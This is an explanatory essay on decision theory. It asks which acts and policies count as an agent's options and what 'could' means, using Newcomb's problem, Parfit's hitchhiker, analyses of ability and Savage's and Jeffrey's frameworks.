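# What "could" means in decision theory, and whether an agent can follow a contradictory policy

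## What is the puzzle about the policies an agent could follow?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose among the things it could do. The theory usually has two parts, a list of what the agent could do and a method for scoring each option. An agent chooses well when no other option scores higher than the one it picks.

Most disputes in decision theory are about how to score acts. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) note in *Cartesian Frames*, a paper on the mathematics of available acts, that much of the formal work on practical rationality evaluates acts from a given set. But the set itself raises questions. It contains acts the agent will never perform, and for some agents a full description of the agent implies this. In what sense, then, could the agent perform them? And if supposing that the agent performs one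 of them leads to a contradiction, should that act be removed from the set?

### Acts, policies and two ways of scoring them

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey defined an act as a proposition "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases", and Garrabrant and colleagues adopt his definition. For example, "I carry an umbrella" can be an act of mine, but "it rains" cannot. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to each situation or observation the agent might meet, such as "carry an umbrella if the sky is grey, leave it at home if the sky is blue". Two observations and two acts give four policies, and ten observations with two acts give 1,024. If there is only one situation, choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act.

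An *option* is an act or policy that counts as available to the agent. The *policy set* is the collection of policies one compares when applying a decision theory.

The usual score is expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines an option's expected utility as the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent takes the option. Two rival theories define this probability differently. *Evidential decision theory* uses an ordinary conditional probability, so an option scores well when taking it would be evidence of a good outcome. *Causal decision theory* counts only the difference that the option itself would make to the outcome. One event can be evidence of another without affecting it. For example, if a coin's bias is unknown, heads on one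 toss is evidence of heads on the next, but the first toss has no effect on the second.

*Determinism* is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. A *perfect predictor* always predicts the agent's acts correctly. Determinism does not guarantee that such a predictor exists, since an agent's acts might follow from the past without anyone being able to work them out. According to *Perfect Predictor*, a wiki entry that Chris Leong started on the AI Alignment Forum, people generally believe perfect predictors are impossible in our universe, based on either quantum uncertainty or ordinary experience. The closest realistic example in the entry is a predictor that has the agent's source code and knows what input the agent will receive. Even that predictor could fail because of a machine error.

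### Three cases

In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, Nozick (1969) introduced philosophers to a case he named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only B ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in B if and only if she forecast one-boxing.

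| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick's predictor is almost certainly right, but not infallible. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) put her accuracy at 99% in *Functional Decision Theory*. With that accuracy, and if dollars measure utility, an evidential decision theorist values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000, so she takes one box. A causal decision theorist reasons that the contents of box B are already settled, so taking box A as well adds $1,000 whatever the chance that B is full. She therefore takes both.

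If the predictor is perfect, no agent ever gets the outcomes in the bottom-left and top-right cells of the table. Some theorists conclude that the agent is then choosing only between $1,000,000 and $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry rejects this as too simple, arguing that the one-boxer would still have done better by taking both boxes. That reply depends on a claim about what would have happened if the agent had done something that, given the prediction, she was never going to do.

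In a second version, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees what is in B before choosing. The predictor fills B if and only if she forecasts that the agent will leave A behind *when it sees a full B*. *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the agent now has four policies instead of two, because it can respond to what it sees. With a perfect predictor, the four policies pay as follows.

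| If B is full | If B is empty | State of B | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| take B only | take B only | full | $1,000,000 |
| take B only | take both | full | $1,000,000 |
| take both | take B only | empty | $0 |
| take both | take both | empty | $1,000 |

The phrase "upon seeing a full B" matters because the predictor could not always keep a promise to fill B exactly when the agent ends up taking one box. She could not keep it with the agent in the third row, which takes both boxes if she fills B and one box if she does not.

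The remaining case comes from *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984). Parfit's car breaks down in a desert at midnight. The only other driver for miles is a stranger, and he promises her a large reward, payable at his home, if she takes him there. He cannot lie convincingly, and he knows he is "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once home, he would gain nothing by paying, so he knows he would not pay. His face shows this, and the stranger leaves him where he is. Parfit used the story, which gives no specific sums, to argue that being purely self-interested can be bad for a person in self-interested terms.

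In Yudkowsky and Soares's later version, the ride costs $1,000, which the hitchhiker would withdraw from a cash machine in town, and being left to die is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Their driver detects lies with 99% accuracy, but suppose she is never wrong and gives a ride to exactly those who will pay. Then a hitchhiker who would pay loses $1,000, one who would not loses the equivalent of $1,000,000, and nobody gets the best result on paper, a free ride. The case has the same structure as the transparent boxes. Arriving in town corresponds to seeing the million, and paying corresponds to leaving the $1,000 on the table. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the agent should pay, although causal and evidential decision theory both imply that the agent should not.

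### One policy followed, many compared

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, present the puzzle in its simplest form, with a deterministic decision procedure inside a deterministic environment, such as an algorithm running in a virtual world. The procedure will select exactly one action, but judging whether that action is the best requires asking what would happen if the procedure selected another. They write that this question seems ill-defined at first sight, yet any decision procedure that is part of its own environment has to face it.

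The usual notation assumes that an agent can choose any of the listed acts, without explaining what makes an act available. Garrabrant and colleagues build their framework from a set of acts, a set of states of the environment, and a function that assigns a possible world to each pair of an act and a state. The result is a generalised version of the payoff table for Newcomb's problem, in which each row is an act and the agent may, by stipulation, pick any row. This is a reasonable way to model a driver choosing between the motorway and the coast road. But researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) observe that once the model of the environment contains a model of the agent, it can be much less clear how to consider alternative actions. The agent's choice is then one more fact in the model, and the rest of the model may already imply it.

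One response is to accept that the list has only one item. *Reference Post*, a forum essay on what it calls trivial decision problems, describes the view that a perfectly defined agent in a perfectly defined universe has only one option, so the answer to "what should it do?" is "the only thing it can do". If the predictor is perfect and the agent sees $1,000,000 in the transparent box, the agent will one-box, and advising it to do so adds nothing. The essay also describes a second reading, in which "what should the agent do?" is about a set of imagined worlds, one for each act. Somebody has to construct these worlds because the description of the problem does not contain them.

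If an agent's policy set contains only the policy it actually follows, the agent always follows the best policy in the set, so no deterministic agent would ever choose badly. Parfit sees the same consequence for a narrower thesis he calls Psychological Determinism, which holds that our desires and dispositions always cause our acts. If "she could not have done otherwise" meant only that her actual desires and dispositions ruled out any other act, nobody could ever act wrongly or irrationally. He thinks determinists can justifiably reject that conclusion, but to do so they must give "could" another meaning.

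A list of every policy one can describe also fails. The hitchhiker's best policy on that list would be to ride into town and then not pay. No hitchhiker has ever done this with a driver who predicts perfectly, and hitchhikers who followed a theory that recommended it would die. So the set of policies an agent could follow must include more than what the agent actually does, but not everything one can describe. The puzzle is what determines which policies belong in the set, and in particular whether a contradiction is enough to exclude one.

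### What people mean by a contradictory policy

The phrase "contradictory policy" covers at least three different things, and an argument about one of them need not carry over to the others.

An *unchosen policy* is a coherent policy that the agent's own program or history does not lead it to follow. For example, taking one box is an unchosen policy for a program that always returns "two boxes" when presented with Newcomb's problem. Another program could follow that policy. A contradiction arises only if we suppose that *this* program follows it, because the program would then both return and not return "two boxes". In a deterministic world, every alternative that an agent weighs and rejects is an unchosen policy, so if this kind of contradiction ruled a policy out, the agent would have no alternatives to compare with the policy it follows.

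A *policy for a situation it prevents* specifies what to do in a situation that cannot arise for an agent that follows it. The standard example is "never pay once in town", since a driver who predicts perfectly leaves behind everyone who has this policy. The LessWrong post *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* describes the problem with asking whether such an agent, standing in town, is rational. The question assumes that the agent is in town, but the facts of the case imply that it is not. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion), so one can "prove" both that refusing to pay is wise and that it is foolish. It also becomes unclear what the driver is predicting about someone who would never pay, since the act she is supposed to foresee would occur in a situation that will not arise.

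Even so, a person can follow this policy. The hitchhiker left in the desert has not broken the rule "if in town, do not pay", because he never reached town. The problem is that part of his policy applies only in a situation that the policy itself prevents.

An agent cannot follow a *policy with no consistent outcome*. Take the rule "have the lamp on tonight if and only if it is off tonight". If the lamp is on, the rule requires it to be off, and if it is off, the rule requires it to be on, so the agent breaks the rule either way. An agent can follow the instruction to switch the lamp on tonight if it was off this morning, because that instruction concerns two different times. Garrabrant calls a fact *controllable* if the agent can both ensure it and prevent it, and *observable* if the agent can make any of its choices depend on it. The lamp rule treats the same fact, whether the lamp is on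 tonight, as both.

### Logic and physical possibility

A policy is logically impossible if the statement that the agent follows it implies a contradiction. It is physically impossible if following it would violate the laws of nature. Anything logically impossible is also physically impossible, but the reverse isn't true. For example, a person jumping over a house is physically impossible but involves no contradiction. Whether a policy is possible in either sense also depends on what we hold fixed, such as the agent's program, its past or the predictor's accuracy, and this choice affects the three kinds of policy differently.

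We don't need to hold anything fixed to show that no agent could follow the lamp rule. The rule has the form "P if and only if not P", which is false whether P is true or false, so changing the laws of nature, the agent or its history would not make the rule possible to follow.

A hitchhiker who never pays in town can be in town without contradiction, unless we add the premise that the driver brings only payers and never errs. *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* shows that a small change to the driver removes the contradiction. Suppose someone draws a number from 1 to 10,000, and the driver picks up everybody when the number is 1 and judges perfectly otherwise. The same hitchhiker can now arrive in town, and we can sensibly ask what he would do there even on a night when the number drawn is 120. In the original case, whether physics also keeps him out of town depends on why the driver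 is always right. If her accuracy follows from the laws of nature and the state of his brain, those facts rule out his arrival. If perfect accuracy is only stipulated in the story, and no real driver could have it, then the laws of nature allow him to arrive and the contradiction comes from the stipulation.

The unchosen policy is the hardest to classify as possible or impossible, because the answer depends on how we describe the agent. If we describe the two-boxing program as a machine, its past and the laws of nature determine that it will return "two boxes", so one-boxing is physically impossible if we hold that past fixed. One-boxing is still logically possible, because there is no contradiction in a machine with different wiring, or in the same machine after a cosmic ray has struck its circuits. But Yudkowsky and Soares describe the agent as a mathematical function that the machine computes.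 A function that gives a certain output on a certain input does so, in their words, "of logical necessity". They compare supposing that it gives another output to supposing that 6288 and 1048 do not add up to 7336. On that description, a different past could have produced a machine that computes some other function, but it could not have changed what this function returns.

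## What do "can" and "could" mean when said of an agent?

When we say that a program that always takes two boxes could have taken one, we are talking about something that never happened. Philosophers have explained this use of "could" in two main ways. On one view, an agent could have done something if she would have done it had she chosen to. On the other, she could have done it if doing it is compatible with certain facts. Both views give wrong answers in some everyday cases, and attempts to repair them have produced several senses of "could", which give different answers about whether an agent could follow particular policies.

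### What she would have done if she had chosen to

*Ability and possibility* (Schwarz 2020) attributes the *conditional analysis* to G. E. Moore's *Ethics* (1912). On this analysis, an agent can do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. Likewise, she could have done it if and only if she would have done it had she chosen to. The analysis is attractive partly because it allows for alternatives in a deterministic world. Even if the past and the laws of nature determined that I would stay at home last night, it can still be true that I would have gone out if I had chosen to.

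The analysis also separates ability from luck. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, imagine a small child, Susie, who hardly ever hits the dartboard and announces that she can hit the bullseye on this throw. We hesitate to agree, just as we hesitate to say that she would hit it if she tried. But Susie can certainly say "The world is everything that is the case", and she would succeed if she tried, even though a small child is unlikely to say it.

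The "if" here has to be the one in "if you had dropped the glass, it would have broken", not the one in elementary logic, which makes a conditional true whenever its first half is false. Kenny (1976), in *Human Abilities and Dynamic Modalities*, remarks that with the logical "if", "one becomes omnipotent by never trying". Mandelkern and colleagues instead use a test from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. To evaluate "if she tried, she would succeed", we consider the possible worlds (complete ways things might have been) where she tries, and check whether she succeeds in the one that differs least from ours.

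In the classic counterexample, from J. L. Austin's essay "Ifs and Cans", a golfer misses a short putt and kicks himself because he knows he could have holed it in those very conditions. He did try, so the closest world in which he tries is the actual world, where he misses. The conditional analysis therefore implies that he could not have holed the putt. Mandelkern and colleagues make the same point about a golfer who has not yet played. We can sensibly say that Jones is able to make this shot, though he might miss if he tries, but not that he would make it if he tried, though he might miss if he tries.

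Other counterexamples involve agents who cannot bring themselves to choose. Keith Lehrer's example is a man with a pathological fear of red candy, whom Mandelkern and colleagues call Larry. When someone offers Larry a bowl of red candy, he seems unable to take one, because nothing could induce him to try. But the closest world in which he tries is arguably one where he doesn't have the phobia, and there he succeeds. Mandelkern and colleagues, who cite Roderick Chisholm for a similar objection, add a man in a coma. If he tried to take a walk, he would be conscious and would walk, but it doesn't follow that he can take a walk now.

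An obvious repair, also requiring that the agent can try, puts "can" back into the definition of "can". If we apply the conditional analysis to this second "can", we have to ask whether she would try if she tried to try, which is no easier to answer.

The analysis also goes wrong about what an agent cannot avoid. Mandelkern and colleagues describe a lift whose two buttons are wired the wrong way round, so that "1" leads to the basement and "B" to the ground floor. John doesn't know this. If he tried not to go to the ground floor, he would press "B" and arrive there. The conditional analysis therefore implies that he cannot avoid the ground floor and, by the same reasoning, that he cannot avoid the basement. These two claims contradict each other, and both are false, since each button takes him to only one of the floors.

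### Abilities as dispositions

Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara try to save the connection between ability and trying by treating abilities as dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces dispositions through words such as "fragile" and "soluble". A fragile vase is disposed to break when struck, and it remains fragile inside bubble wrap even though it would not break if dropped. Philosophers say that the wrapping *masks* the disposition. If an ability is a disposition to succeed when one tries, Austin's golfer can keep his ability despite the miss, just as the wrapped vase stays fragile.

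This helps less with Larry. His arm would still do what he tried to make it do, so he is disposed to take a candy when he tries. His phobia prevents him from trying in the first place. A defender could add another disposition, such as a disposition to try when there is good reason to, but would then have to explain why Larry lacks it and is not merely prevented from showing it.

We also need to know in which circumstances the agent is supposed to succeed. *Abilities to do otherwise*, which criticises Vihvelin's account, argues that a disposition is defined partly by the circumstances in which we expect it to show itself. Mandelkern and colleagues draw a related distinction between general and specific abilities. If the vase on my desk is in bubble wrap that I can't remove, I still have the general ability to break vases, but "I can break this vase right now by dropping it" is false. An agent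 makes each choice in particular circumstances, so its general abilities don't settle what it can do in them.

### Compatible with which facts?

The linguist Angelika Kratzer explains "can" as compatibility with the facts that matter in the conversation. Her example, "Hydrangeas can grow here", is true if the local soil and climate allow hydrangeas to grow, whether or not anyone tries anything. In terms of possible worlds, "S can do A" is true if and only if S does A in at least one world where the relevant facts hold. "S must do A" is true if and only if S does A in every such world.

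The same "can" sentence about the same person may be true or false depending on which facts we hold fixed. Schwarz discusses the example "Charley can play the piano". Charley is a trained pianist on an Arctic expedition with no piano. If we hold fixed only his training and the dexterity of his fingers, the sentence is true, because he plays in some of the possible worlds that share those facts. If we also hold fixed that there is no piano within reach, it is false. If we hold fixed only his physical capacity to learn, the sentence would be true even if he had never had a lesson.

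Kratzer later added a second step for sentences such as "I can't come to the party; I have to look after my children". The speaker's location and the state of the roads don't prevent her from coming. So after fixing the facts, we rank the remaining worlds by some standard, here her obligations. "She can come" is true only if she comes in one of the top-ranked worlds. The account covers duties and permissions as well as abilities. It also explains why "ought" implies "can", because if an agent does A in the best remaining worlds, she does it in at least one remaining world.

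Kirschbaum (2025), in *Nihil Obstat*, describes our everyday judgments in a similar way, drawing on an outline by David Lewis published in 2023. We judge that someone is able to perform a basic action when nothing stands in the way, which means she might perform it. What we count as an obstacle depends on the kind of ability we have in mind. Kirschbaum argues that understanding how we make these judgments lets us reject some seemingly compelling arguments against free will.

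### The time traveller and his grandfather

Lewis (1976), in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, used the compatibility reading to answer an argument that time travel is impossible. Tim hates his grandfather, who died in bed in 1957. He builds a time machine, travels to 1920 and buys the best rifle he can find. One winter day in 1921, he waits at a window as Grandfather approaches, twenty yards away. Tim is an excellent shot, the air is still and the door is locked, so by ordinary standards he can kill Grandfather.

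But Grandfather did not die in 1921. He had a son in 1922, and the son had Tim in 1949. There is only one 1921, so if Tim killed Grandfather then, Grandfather would both die and not die that year. This seems to show that Tim cannot kill him. According to the argument, if Tim both can and cannot kill him, there could be no such time traveller.

Lewis replies that both claims are true and don't conflict, because they rely on different facts. Killing Grandfather is compatible with the facts about the rifle, Tim's skill and the line of fire, but not with a larger set of facts that includes Grandfather's survival. He compares this to speaking Finnish. Relative to the facts about his larynx and nervous system, Lewis can speak it, while an ape can't. Relative to a larger set that includes his never having learned the language, he can't speak it either. We may use either set, but we mustn't switch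 between them in the middle of an argument.

In the story, Tim fails for some ordinary reason, such as a distracting noise or a loss of nerve. Lewis compares him with Tom, an ordinary gunman with the same rifle and skill who is waiting to shoot Grandfather's business partner. Tom fails too, and the partner lives until 1934. Tom's success is incompatible with the partner's survival until then, but nobody concludes that Tom was unable to shoot him. We ignore facts about the future when we ask what someone can do. Tim's case confuses us because Grandfather's survival is in the future of 1921 but in Tim's own remembered past.

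Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, takes Lewis to mean *logical* compatibility. If so, the facts we hold fixed usually have to include the laws of nature. For example, a description of an ape's throat and brain does not logically imply that the ape will never speak Finnish unless we add the laws that connect anatomy with speech.

Lewis extends his reply to fatalists, who hold that nobody can do anything except what they actually do. Lewis was not going to vote Republican in the autumn of 1976. A fatalist might argue that he couldn't, because it was already true in 1548 that he wouldn't. Lewis answers that this is a fact about 1976, though the fatalist presents it as one about 1548.

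He treats foreknowledge in the same way. Suppose Tim knows, as he takes aim, that he will fail. Nobody can know something false, so his success is incompatible with what he knows. But his knowledge consists of his present belief that he will fail and the fact that this belief is correct. Only that fact is incompatible with his success, and it is not entirely about the moment when he takes aim.

Lewis answers the objection that if Tim had killed Grandfather, there would have been a contradiction. He points out that supposing *anything* that didn't happen leads to a contradiction if we hold everything else fixed. For example, we contradict ourselves if we suppose that Tom shot his target but keep the part of the story in which he missed. We should instead change as much of the rest as consistency requires. Perhaps Tim would have been somebody else's grandson, or a man created in 1920 with false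 memories. It is hard to say which change is smallest, but it is certainly not one that leaves a contradiction in the story.

Vihvelin (1996), in *What time travelers cannot do*, replied that a time traveller cannot kill the baby who is her younger self. Vranas (2009), in *What time travelers may be able to do*, sets out the argument's two premises: someone who would fail to do a thing no matter how hard or how often she tried cannot do it, and a time traveller who tried to kill her younger self would always fail. The argument brings back the conditional idea of ability in a weaker form. Being bound to miss every time would show that Austin's golfer was unable to hole the putt, but a single miss does not show this.

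The premise about endless failure has a possible exception. Mandelkern and colleagues consider a healthy man who can breathe normally for the next five minutes, but who would fail however hard he tried, because concentrating on his breathing would make it abnormal. This exception probably does not cover Tim, since trying to shoot someone does not usually get in the way of shooting him.

The harder question is whether Tim would always fail. He would if we hold fixed that his target survives to become his grandfather. But on Lewis's method we may have to give up that assumption when we suppose another shot. Vihvelin's argument requires that something goes wrong in all the closest worlds where Tim tries again. If in some of them he hits a man who turns out not to be his grandfather, her second premise fails. Her argument therefore doesn't show that Lewis has misunderstood "can" unless we first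 agree on which worlds are closest to Tim's. Theodore Sider and Ira Kiourti have also criticised her argument, and Vranas criticises it on different grounds.

### The lucky bullseye and the unseen card

Kenny's objection to the compatibility reading is that abilities don't obey the logic of possibility. That logic contains two principles that are hard to doubt. Writing ◇p for "p is possible", they are:

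- p → ◇p (whatever happens is possible)
- ◇(p or q) → (◇p or ◇q) (if one of two things is possible, then the first is possible or the second is)

Suppose a beginner at darts happens to hit the bullseye. It was obviously possible for her to hit it, but Kenny denies that she had the ability to, so the first principle fails for ability. Suppose next that a shuffled pack lies face down on the table. You can draw a card that is either red or black, since any card will do. But you don't seem able to draw a red card in a single attempt, and you don't seem able to draw a black one either. So the second principle also fails for ability.

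Our judgments about the first principle conflict. *Abilities and Success* points out that past success seems to imply past ability, and that "she can't" seems to imply "she won't". Schwarz notes that it sounds odd to say "Maisy wasn't able to open the safe, but she did open it", even when she opened it by luck. We may judge ability differently before and after the event.

Mark Brown responded, in a 1988 paper on the logic of ability, by combining two kinds of possibility. *Week 2*, a set of seminar notes by Mandelkern (2024), quotes Brown's idea that ability requires success to be "(at least) reliable and (perhaps) reproducible". We can represent each action an agent might take as a set of worlds, with one world for each way the action could turn out. An agent is able to bring about p if at least one of these sets contains only worlds where p is true.

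This account supports Kenny's judgments in both examples. In the darts example, the set for "throw" contains a world where the beginner hits the bullseye, several where she misses, and one where the dart lands in the wall. She is therefore not able to hit the bullseye, even if the actual world is the one where she hits it. In the card example, the agent draws a red card in some worlds in the set for "draw a card" and a black card in the rest. The agent is therefore able to draw a card that is red or black, but is not able to draw a red card and is not able to draw a black one.

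Brown's account has difficulty with what an agent cannot avoid. It says that I cannot avoid p if nothing I might do guarantees that p is false. Suppose I am forced to draw a card from the pack. Nothing I might do guarantees that the card isn't red, so on this account I cannot avoid drawing a red card. But nothing I might do guarantees that it is red, so I also cannot avoid drawing one that isn't. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan reject the account because when we say that someone cannot avoid something, we mean that it will happen whatever she does, while Brown's condition requires only that it might.

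Their own proposal returns to the conditional analysis but changes what the agent tries. An agent can do A if there is some "practically available" act such that, if she tried to do *that*, she would do A. Roughly, an act is practically available if she could reasonably settle on it as a way of doing A or of not doing A, which normally requires her to know that it is such a way. Larry could not reasonably settle on taking the candy, so it need not count as available to him. The golfer could have holed the putt if some other aim would have worked.

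Mandelkern and colleagues test the proposal with an example in which a plane is falling and its console has a hundred buttons, one of which turns on the autopilot. Lizzie doesn't know which one. If the crew ask whether anyone can turn on the autopilot, she would mislead them by answering "I can". Yet an onlooker who knows the console could truly say that she can, because she only has to push the seventh button. Mandelkern and colleagues conclude that "can" has a subjective reading, based on what the agent knows, and an objective one, based on all the facts. The objective reading still requires skill. An expert with unusually heavy darts is able to hit the bullseye, because he only has to adjust for the weight, but it isn't clear that Susie, who isn't an expert, is able to, even if someone tells her the darts are heavy.

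For a single draw from the pack, they keep Kenny's second principle, and they let it fail only for general abilities. If you drew a card, it would be red or black, so one of "you can draw a red card" and "you can draw a black card" is true, but it may be indeterminate which. This counts against their view if, like Kenny, one thinks that both sentences are plainly false. On his blog, Schwarz discusses a more recent theory by Paolo Santorio (2024), which starts from cases where people reject both "she is able to hit the bullseye" and its denial.

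In *Ability and possibility*, Schwarz keeps Kratzer's account of "can" and distinguishes two senses of doing the act. Maisy stands in front of a safe and doesn't know its combination, 448-961-5237. She can dial that number, which would open the safe, so she can open it *effectively*. But she cannot open it *transparently*, which means opening it through a decision that gives her good reason to believe that she will succeed if the act is in her control at all. That condition allows for people like Dotty, who wrongly believes that the only door in the room is locked. She can still open the door transparently, because she knows what to do if it is unlocked.

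On the effective reading, both principles that Kenny questioned hold. You can draw a red card, since you can make a movement that would in fact draw one. On the transparent reading, both fail, because no decision open to you gives you good reason to expect red in particular.

The transparent reading also violates a third principle, that equivalent descriptions are interchangeable. Cyril can recite "3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3". If he doesn't know that these are the first ten digits of π, he can't transparently recite the first ten digits of π, although it is mathematically impossible to do one without doing the other. So for Schwarz, whether an agent has an ability can depend on how we describe the act.

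### What it means to say that an agent could follow a policy

The readings differ as follows when we apply them to "this agent could follow policy P".

| Reading | "This agent could follow policy P" is true if... |
|---|---|
| Conditional | it would follow P if it tried to |
| Dispositional | it is disposed to follow P when it tries to |
| Compatibility | its following P is compatible with the facts we hold fixed |
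| Reliable success | something it might do guarantees that it follows P |
| Available act | there is a practically available act such that, if it tried to do that act, it would follow P |
| Transparent | in some world that shares the facts we hold fixed, it follows P through a decision that gives it good reason to expect to |

The program that always takes two boxes may work by scoring both acts and choosing the one with the higher score. We can then give "trying" a meaning by asking whether the program would take one box if one-boxing had the higher score, and the answer may be yes. If the program instead prints "two boxes" without comparing anything, nothing in it corresponds to trying. Mandelkern and colleagues face a similar problem with "this elevator is able to carry three thousand pounds", and suggest that the sentence is about what a person could make the elevator do. On that reading,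 "the program could take one box" would be about what its operator could make it do.

On the compatibility reading, the program could take one box given only its hardware, which would run other code equally well, but not given its hardware, code and input together. Lewis's reply to the fatalist gives no reason to leave out the code, because the code exists before the choice and explains it, and so isn't a disguised fact about the future.

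His treatment of foreknowledge is more useful for Newcomb's problem. The predictor's forecast has two parts, her belief that the agent will take both boxes and the fact that she is right. Taking one box is compatible with her having that belief, unless something else about the past guarantees that such beliefs are correct. It is incompatible only with her being right, which depends partly on the agent's later choice.

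An agent can follow some policies effectively but not transparently. Suppose box B is opaque and the policy is "take only B if it is full, and take both boxes if it is empty". The agent could follow this policy effectively, since the policy prescribes one of the agent's two available acts whatever B contains. It could not follow the policy transparently without some clue to what is in B. The same agent can transparently follow "take only B", even though both policies prescribe the same act when B is full.

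On any of these readings, no agent could follow the rule "have the lamp on tonight if and only if it is off tonight". An agent can *try* to follow it, perhaps by flicking the switch all evening. Ignoring certain facts made it true that Tim can kill his grandfather, but ignoring facts does not make it possible to follow a rule that contradicts itself.

Maier (2013), in *The Agentive Modalities*, takes the decision theorist's notion of an option as basic and uses it to explain what "can" means when said of agents, rather than the reverse. If he is right, we cannot find out which policies are options by first working out which ones the agent could follow, because that already requires knowing its options.

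## Which acts and policies count as options?

Maier treats the notion of an option as basic, but a decision theorist still has to say which options an agent has. The two main answers come from Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey. Savage ranked every act he could define mathematically, including many that nobody could perform. Jeffrey counted as acts only propositions that the agent can make true, which gives a smaller set that is harder to identify.

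### Savage's impossible acts

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage separates *states* of the world, which the agent does not control, from *outcomes*, which she cares about. An act is any function that assigns one outcome to each state. Suppose a walker is deciding whether to take an umbrella. All four rows of this table are acts in Savage's sense.

| Act | It rains | No rain falls |
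|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella | soaked in the rain | dry under a clear sky, hands free |
| Take the umbrella | dry thanks to my umbrella in the rain | dry under a clear sky, carrying an umbrella |
| Take it only if it will rain | dry thanks to my umbrella in the rain | dry under a clear sky, hands free |
| Constant act | dry thanks to my umbrella in the rain | dry thanks to my umbrella in the rain |

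The walker can take the umbrella or leave it. She could take it only if it will rain, but she would have to know the weather in advance. Nobody could perform the constant act that assigns the outcome "dry in the rain" to both states, because it would keep her dry in the rain on a day without rain. There are 16 functions from the two states to the four outcomes, and 12 of them, including this one, pair at least one state with an outcome that contradicts it.

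Describing the outcomes more vaguely, for example as "dry" or "wet", would avoid the contradictions, but it can violate Savage's requirement that an outcome be equally good in whatever state it occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of drinking lemonade, which is better on a hot day than on a cold one. To meet the requirement, we have to describe the outcome as "I drink lemonade in hot weather". Savage's ranking must then include a contradictory act that yields this outcome when the weather is cold, and more precise descriptions add more such acts.

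Savage includes these acts because he wants to work out an agent's beliefs and desires from her preferences. His theorem shows that if her preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, we can represent her as maximising expected utility, using exactly one assignment of probabilities to the states. We get the probabilities from her preferences among bets. If she would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if a coin lands heads, she thinks rain is more likely than heads. We get the utilities from her preferences among constant acts. A constant act yields the same outcome in every state, so her opinion about the states doesn't affect how much she values it. These comparisons require particular combinations of states and outcomes, so Savage includes every combination.

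The philosopher John Broome calls this the Rectangular Field Assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which draws on his discussion, objects that a rational agent seems to have no reason to form preferences among acts that make no sense. Acts that do make sense can still be far-fetched. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, objects that Savage's agent must rank acts she considers impossible, such as making a nuclear attack depend on a coin flip.

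Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, try to use fewer impossible acts. They focus on the assumption that every outcome has a constant act, which Peter Fishburn, James Joyce and others had already criticised. The difficulty appears in one of Savage's own examples, in which a man has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. One possible outcome is a good six-egg omelette. A constant act for that outcome would produce the good omelette even if the sixth egg were rotten. The man can imagine such a miracle, but he also has to rank it alongside things he might really do.

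Gaifman and Liu prove that two constant acts are enough, as long as the agent prefers one to the other and every act we want to score has finitely many possible outcomes. Suppose one constant act yields $100 and the other yields nothing, and give these outcomes utilities of 1 and 0. Bets between the two prizes reveal the agent's probabilities. We can then find the utility of the omelette without asking the man about a six-egg omelette made with a rotten egg. We use an act that yields the omelette if the sixth egg is good and nothing if it is rotten. If he gives the egg an 80% chance of being good and values this act exactly as much as a 40% chance of $100, the utility of the omelette is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5.

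Gaifman and Liu's method does not need the contradictory act in the table, but it still uses acts that an ordinary agent could not perform. It assumes that we can combine any two acts by following one in some states and the other in the rest. For example, we can combine taking the umbrella with leaving it to get "take it only if it will rain", which an agent would need foreknowledge to follow.

### Jeffrey's propositions

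Jeffrey treats states and outcomes as propositions too, and he scores them in the same way as acts. He values a proposition *p* by dividing it into the different ways it could be true, *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, and averaging their values:

Des(*p*) = Σ Des(*p*ᵢ) × P(*p*ᵢ | *p*)

Here Des stands for desirability, and P(*p*ᵢ | *p*) is the probability of *p*ᵢ given *p*. To value "I take the umbrella", the walker considers how good it would be to take it in the rain and in dry weather, and weights each value by the probability of that weather given that she takes it.

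Jeffrey ranks only propositions to which the agent gives a probability above zero. The proposition "I am dry thanks to my umbrella in the rain, and no rain falls" cannot be true, so it has probability zero and Jeffrey does not rank it. His theorem needs nothing like the Rectangular Field Assumption.

However, the ranking also contains propositions about the weather, and the formula doesn't show which propositions are acts, so we need a separate account of what the agent can make true. The restriction to positive probabilities also causes trouble for an agent who is certain of her own choice, because an unchosen policy stays in Jeffrey's ranking only while she is less than certain that she won't follow it. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that an agent could not deliberate about an act if its model of the world gave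 that act probability zero. The paper therefore requires the model to give every act a positive probability, even though it assumes that the agent's actual policy is deterministic.

### How to describe an option

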